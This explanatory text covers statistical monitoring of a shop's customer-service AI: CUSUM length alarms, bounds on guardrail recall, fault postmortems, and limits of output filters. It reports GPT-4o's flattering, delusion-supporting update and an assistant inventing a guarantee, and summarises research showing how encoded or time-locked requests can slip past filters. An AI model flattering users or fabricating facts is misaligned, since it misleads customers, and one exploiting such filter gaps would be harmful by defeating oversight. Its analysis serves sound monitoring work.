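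A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that an average would discard once they left its window. For each response, the software calculates z, the logarithm of its length minus the baseline average, in standard deviations. It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect, so about 0.05 here. A 220-token response has a z of 0.095 and adds 0.045 to the total. A 100-token response subtracts about 0.74, but the total can't go below zero. In normal traffic, subtracting the allowance from each response's z keeps bringing the total back down. After a 10% rise in response length, the total climbs by an average of 0.045 per response until it passes an alarm level.

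If the shop sets that level at 80, false alarms come about once a week by a standard approximation, roughly as often as if it checked separate blocks of 1,000 responses against a limit of three standard errors. The CUSUM detects a 10% rise after about 1,550 responses on average, compared with 2,000 or slightly more for the blocks. For a 5% rise, it takes about 7,000 responses, compared with 14,000 for the blocks. To detect shorter responses as well, the shop needs a second running total for negative deviations.

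All these calculations assume that responses vary independently around a known baseline. A burst of customers asking about the same recall breaks that assumption and makes false alarms more common. The mix of questions can also change even if the model stays the same. If warranty questions replaced tracking questions in 10% of conversations, the average on the logarithmic scale would rise by 0.26, as much as if every response became 30% longer. The shop can avoid this false alarm by keeping a separate average or CUSUM for each kind of question.

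## Why some failures leave nothing to detect

Suppose Priya has sent back her £40 kettle. The shop keeps £5.50 for return postage, so she should get £34.50. Here are a correct reply and a wrong one:

> We have received your kettle. We will refund £34.50 to your card within five working days.

> We have received your kettle. We will refund £43.50 to your card within five working days.

In the second reply, the model has swapped two digits of the refund. Both replies are the same length and neither contains personal data, so the personal-data filter and the length monitor must treat them the same way. Changing the thresholds doesn't help, because a length threshold low enough to flag the wrong refund would also flag the right one.

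### The most a guardrail can achieve

A guardrail acts only on the features it computes, such as the number of tokens in a response or the list of spans that look like personal data. How well it can work depends on how much those features differ between failures and normal responses. Statisticians measure this difference with total variation distance.

To find it, take any set of feature values, such as "more than 4,017 tokens" or "between 50 and 60 tokens". Subtract the share of normal responses in that set from the share of failures in it. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both groups, and 1 if the groups never overlap. For any guardrail that uses these features:

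recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A guardrail flags a chosen set of feature values. Its recall is the share of failures with those values, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal responses with them. Recall minus false-positive rate is therefore one of the differences already compared, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

More advanced software has the same limit. A neural network trained on token counts is still only a rule for which counts to flag, and randomizing that rule can't make it better than the best fixed rule.

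If wrong refunds always look like the one above, the distance is zero and recall equals the false-positive rate. A guardrail that caught 90% of the wrong refunds would also flag 90% of the right ones, so the responses it flagged would be no more likely to be wrong than responses picked at random.

Other failures may differ slightly in length. Suppose wrong answers have a median of 220 tokens and correct ones 200, and both follow the log-normal curve from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The centres of the two curves are then d = ln(220/200) = 0.095 apart. For two bell curves of equal width:

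total variation distance = 2Φ(d/2) − 1 = 0.038

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Recall can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most 3.8 percentage points. The rule that reaches this limit flags every response longer than about 210 tokens. It catches 51.9% of wrong answers but also flags 48.1% of correct ones, which makes it useless in practice.

The threshold of 4,017 tokens catches about 0.18% of the wrong answers and flags 0.135% of the correct ones. If 1,000 of the day's 100,000 responses are wrong, the monitor raises about 135 alarms, and roughly two of them are for wrong answers. Picking 135 responses at random would find 1.35 wrong answers on average.

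### Faults that affect few responses

If a fault makes every response 10% longer, the shop can detect it by averaging about 1,000 responses, as the previous section explained. But if the fault lengthens only one response in 100 by that amount, the average moves by a hundredth as much, and the shop needs 100² = 10,000 times as many responses to detect it. That is about ten million responses, or 100 days of the shop's traffic.

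A large AI company could collect ten million responses much faster, but ordinary changes in traffic would probably hide such a small shift. In the previous section's example, if 37 of the shop's 100,000 daily conversations changed from parcel tracking to warranties, the average would move as much as it does with the fault.

Engineers can avoid this dilution if they know how to divide the traffic. If all the affected responses come from one server, a separate average for that server would show the change after about 1,000 of its responses. But the fault might instead depend on the customer's language, the length of the conversation or the version of an app, and the engineers would have to be tracking the right one.

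### Faults that users noticed first

AI companies have published several accounts of faults like this in their own models or the software around them. The companies were running far more checks than a length monitor at the time.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One was easy to see. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A simple program could flag the stray characters, since they are very rare in normal English answers. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

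The other two mostly made answers worse without such an obvious sign. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

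The third fault sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's options, leaving it to choose a less suitable one. The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic undid the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Before these faults, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules, which protect users, also made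 the faults harder to find because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

The visible fault lasted eight days and the misrouting lasted 30, but the comparison is imperfect. Complaints were already building up when the stray characters first appeared, so engineers were starting to look for faults anyway.

Anthropic doesn't give figures for response length. If misrouted answers had been 10% longer than usual, detecting the fault from average length would have taken about 15 million responses when 0.8% were misrouted, but only about 39,000 when 16% were. If they had been the usual length, the average would not have revealed the fault however many responses were measured.

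OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update went to everyone, so dilution was not the problem. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions. A reply that praises a bad business plan can be as long as one that criticises it, and neither has to contain personal data.

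According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update on datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality, run safety evaluations, and given the new model to a small number of users. The results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for excessive agreeableness, so the company launched the update.

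After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could tell by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was quick compared with the misrouting fault, probably because so many people were using the changed model at once.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The main product metrics and the team's own use of Codex had shown no immediate sign of a problem. The team made it easier for users to send feedback and soon had more than 100 reports a day to sort through.

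The team found several small problems instead of one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so the team removed it. Another fault could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it would hardly change an average, but a user who received a sentence in Korean could report it immediately.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes. One was a deliberate reduction in how much the model reasoned by default, which Anthropic reversed after users objected. The other two had unintended effects.

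On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release.

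This bug did leave a trace outside the text. Deleting the reasoning kept the servers from reusing stored work from earlier turns, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A monitor that tracked how often each session reused stored work might have flagged the bug, though a filter on the responses would probably have found nothing.

In the other change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to keep text between tool calls even shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, the company tested the prompt line by line on a wider set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on 20 April. As with the conciseness reminder in *BenchOverflow*, a length monitor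 would have detected the intended shortening but not the loss of quality.

All these accounts come from companies explaining their own mistakes, and they include only faults that somebody noticed. A fault that makes one answer in a thousand slightly worse may never lead to an investigation.

### Invented facts

A language model can also produce false statements even when all the software around it works properly. Suppose a customer asks whether the kettle's heating element has its own guarantee, and the shop's help pages don't mention one. The model might reply, "Yes, the heating element is covered for five years."

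Nothing in this sentence shows that it is false, and it would be true if the shop did offer a five-year guarantee. It is short, polite and relevant, and contains no personal data. Models learn which words tend to follow others, and many real guarantees use almost exactly these words.

Unlike a repetition loop, an invented detail doesn't leave a visible fault in the text. A guardrail that receives only the reply can't check the guarantee against the shop's terms, so it can at best judge whether the guarantee is plausible. The customer may not notice the error either, at least until the element fails in the third year.

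### Theoretical limits of filtering

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters have limits even when they check every word of a text. They study filters that try to block text because of its meaning or effect rather than because it contains a banned word or pattern.

Their first argument applies to models that write computer programs. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malicious software as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

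The second argument applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow instructions to encode its answer, and that the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking answer could then encode a forbidden one. If a filter has to block every text that some user could decode into something forbidden, it must block either everything or nothing.

The conclusion is strict because the requirement is extremely strict. The shop needs a filter that catches most of the addresses its assistant leaks by accident. Those addresses aren't in code, so the filter doesn't have to defeat every possible code. The shop could also restrict the assistant to a list of approved replies. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this would prevent unexpected output, but it would make the model much less useful.

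*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that a model can exist for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and find the request, but the filter does not. The proof assumes, as is common in cryptography, that such puzzles exist.

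This is a different limit from the total variation bound. In the refund example, the features are identical, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a guardrail that had only those features. In Ball and colleagues' example, the harmful and harmless requests do differ, but the filter can't calculate the difference in the time it has. Assuming that the filter is faster than the model it protects is reasonable, because few operators would pay for a filter as large as that model.

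Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, there could be another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient output filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe.

This conclusion is well supported if "safe" means a guarantee against every possible model and attacker, but it doesn't imply that filters fail on ordinary traffic. Ball and colleagues describe the model's behaviour in their main proof as contrived, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. A card number in a reply is easy to recognise, and the results about time-lock puzzles don't change that.

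The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack that used a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity to steal more than $60 million from programs running on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbeatable, particularly against people trying to beat it, but removing the filter would only make it easier for them.

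### Checks with more information

A failure that is invisible in one feature may be obvious in another. Adding a feature never reduces the total variation distance between failures and normal responses, because a guardrail can ignore the feature. The distance increases only if the feature adds information that helps distinguish them. In the refund example, a second length monitor wouldn't help, but the order record would show whether the response was correct.

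The shop's software could look up the price and the postage charge, subtract the postage from the price, and compare the result with the amount in the reply. It would reject £43.50 every time and pass £34.50 every time, so for this failure the total variation distance would rise from 0 to 1. For a reply about returns, the software could compare the stated period with the one on the returns page.

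Checking a reply against a source works only if the source is correct and the software has found the right one. If the returns page still has last year's rules, the check will approve a wrong answer and may reject a correct one. The check also needs a rule for statements the source doesn't mention, such as the invented guarantee on the heating element. Blocking them all would stop the guarantee, but also harmless remarks about removing limescale. A reply can also match its source and still mislead a customer by leaving out an exception.

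A second language model can judge what a response means, so it may catch a contradiction or a bad argument that a token count would miss. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested this on step-by-step solutions to maths problems, using the CRC Monitor described in the previous section. After each step, a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning estimates the chance that the solution is correct. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where this estimate falls below its calibrated threshold.

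*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that the monitor caught about 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong solutions with a false-alarm limit of 20%. On average, it raised the alarm about 40% of the way through a solution, early enough to avoid finishing many of them. A more complicated method, which learned from the whole history of scores, caught 76% but took longer.

Precision again depends on how common failures are. Haiku solved 90% of the problems. In 100,000 solutions with the same error rate, the monitor would catch about 7,500 of the 10,000 wrong ones but could also flag up to 18,000 correct ones, which would make its precision 29%. The other model in the test, an older and much smaller one from Mistral, solved only 26%. Catching 80% of its wrong solutions, the figure given earlier, would mean a precision of about 92%. So when a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the monitor's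 alarms can be false, even if the monitor is just as good at detecting mistakes.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also tests a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probabilities that the model gives its own words. A step got a low score if it contained a word that the model had given a low probability. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this method caught around half of the Mistral model's wrong solutions. The separate checking model caught more than 90%.

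Measured by the bound, the model's own confidence separated wrong solutions from right ones by about 20 percentage points, and the checking model separated them by more than 60. Both used the same threshold method, so the difference came from the signal. Wrong maths is also a favourable test, because the checking model can work through each step itself, whereas it can't tell from the text alone whether the shop guarantees its heating elements.

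The operator can also calibrate the threshold to limit missed failures instead of false alarms, but this requires a collection of known failures. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that keeping misses low caused many false alarms, as the bound predicts. False alarms were more common with the Haiku model than with the Mistral model.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor can be good at ranking agents' failures above their successes, yet give few useful alarms when the false-alarm rate has to be low. Suppose the scores of failures and normal responses follow equally wide bell curves centered two standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen failure then gets a worse score than a randomly chosen normal response 92% of the time. But a threshold that triggers an alarm on only 0.1% of normal responses catches only 14% of failures.

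A guardrail's accuracy also depends on what it examines. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) tests a guardrail that looks for requests unlike those a system is meant to handle. Earlier methods usually examined only the request, which makes disguised or ambiguous requests hard to classify. PROOD also examines the model's response, which can show how the model interpreted the request. Across three benchmarks, its largest improvement over earlier methods raised F1 from 0.871 to 0.934.

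This is the largest reported gain, and it comes from a test of recognising unsuitable requests. The result doesn't show that PROOD would detect a wrong refund, since the customer's question and the reply would both look normal.

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code also suggests that context helps, but only if the judge is capable enough to use it. The company gave two of its models the code change that had caused the lost reasoning and the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough to measure either model's recall, and the engineers already knew where to look.

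A judge model can make the same mistakes as the model it checks, particularly if both learned from similar text. If both have learned that kettles usually have a two-year guarantee, the judge may approve "two years" for a kettle with a one-year guarantee. Giving the judge the shop's guarantee terms would help much more than asking it to think harder.

**Human review of a sample.** A person with access to the order can spot the wrong refund, and can also notice a kind of fault that nobody has written a test for. If 1% of responses are wrong, reviewing 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one:

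1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951

Reading 300 responses at a minute each takes five hours. Detecting a fault this common from the average length would take about ten million responses, so reviewers need far fewer, provided they recognise the mistake. For a fault in one response in 10,000, however, they would need to read about 30,000 responses, which would take 500 hours. The sample also has to be random, because reviewers who read only the responses flagged by the length monitor will learn very little about wrong answers of ordinary length.

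Users check far more responses, and they noticed most of the faults in the companies' accounts. But they don't notice every fault, or report every one they notice. Priya may complain if her refund is £9 too small, but she has less reason to complain if it is £9 too large. Many customers wouldn't know that an answer about their legal rights was wrong.

The shop can regularly send its assistant test questions with known answers, such as the refund on a sample order. Because the questions and correct answers stay the same, a rise in wrong answers points to a fault in the system. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

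A test can still miss a small or rare fault. If the assistant normally answers 80% of the questions correctly, the test needs about 1,600 questions for a fall to 77% to stand out by three standard errors. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random would affect only about eight questions in a set of 1,000, and the model might answer some of those correctly anyway.

The test questions also have to resemble the situations where the fault occurs. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that asked all its questions in quick succession would never trigger it. Similarly, Burt and colleagues point out that deliberate attacks by testers concentrate on unusual cases and miss most of the risks in ordinary use.

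Some failures can be prevented without detecting them. The shop's payment software could block any refund larger than the item's price, so Priya would never receive £43.50 for her £40 kettle, even if the assistant had promised it. The order database could return only the logged-in customer's own orders, so the model couldn't copy a stranger's address from it, even by mistake. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls like these, along with user monitoring, because computer security has long dealt with problems that no detector can fully solve.

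Rules like these depend on correct information about who is asking and what they may do. They also allow mistakes within the permitted range. A refund of £40 would pass the price rule even if the correct amount was £34.50. A rule can easily specify that the courier may have Priya's phone number, but it can't easily specify that he may use it only for the delivery, which is the problem of context discussed earlier.

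### Several checks together

Since every check misses something, it is tempting to use many and block a response if any of them objects. The false alarms then add up. If five independent checks each flag 10% of harmless responses, the share that at least one of them flags is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The checks would block or send for review about 41,000 of the shop's 100,000 responses on a day when nothing was wrong. To keep the total at 1%, each check could flag only about 0.2% of responses.

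As with two personal-data filters, the benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same failures. Suppose each one catches half of all failures. In the third column below, the checks miss failures independently of one another. In the fourth, 40% of failures are invisible to all five, and the checks are independent on the rest:

| Rule | Harmless responses flagged | Failures caught, independent misses | Failures caught, shared blind spot |
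|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Any of the five objects | 41% | 97% | 60% |
| At least two object | 8% | 81% | 60% |

If the checks miss failures independently, requiring two objections catches more failures than a single check and flags fewer harmless responses. If the checks share a blind spot, blocking a response whenever any of them objects catches only ten percentage points more failures than one check, and flags four times as many harmless responses. Requiring two objections avoids the extra false alarms, but no voting rule can catch more than 60% of the failures. To catch more, the shop needs a check that uses different information.

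Checks often share blind spots because they use the same kind of evidence. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to its training signals. The trial before launch relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

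The expert testers had different evidence because they had spent a long time talking to the model and judged its behaviour against OpenAI's own guidelines. The favourable results from the other tests outnumbered theirs, and OpenAI followed the majority.
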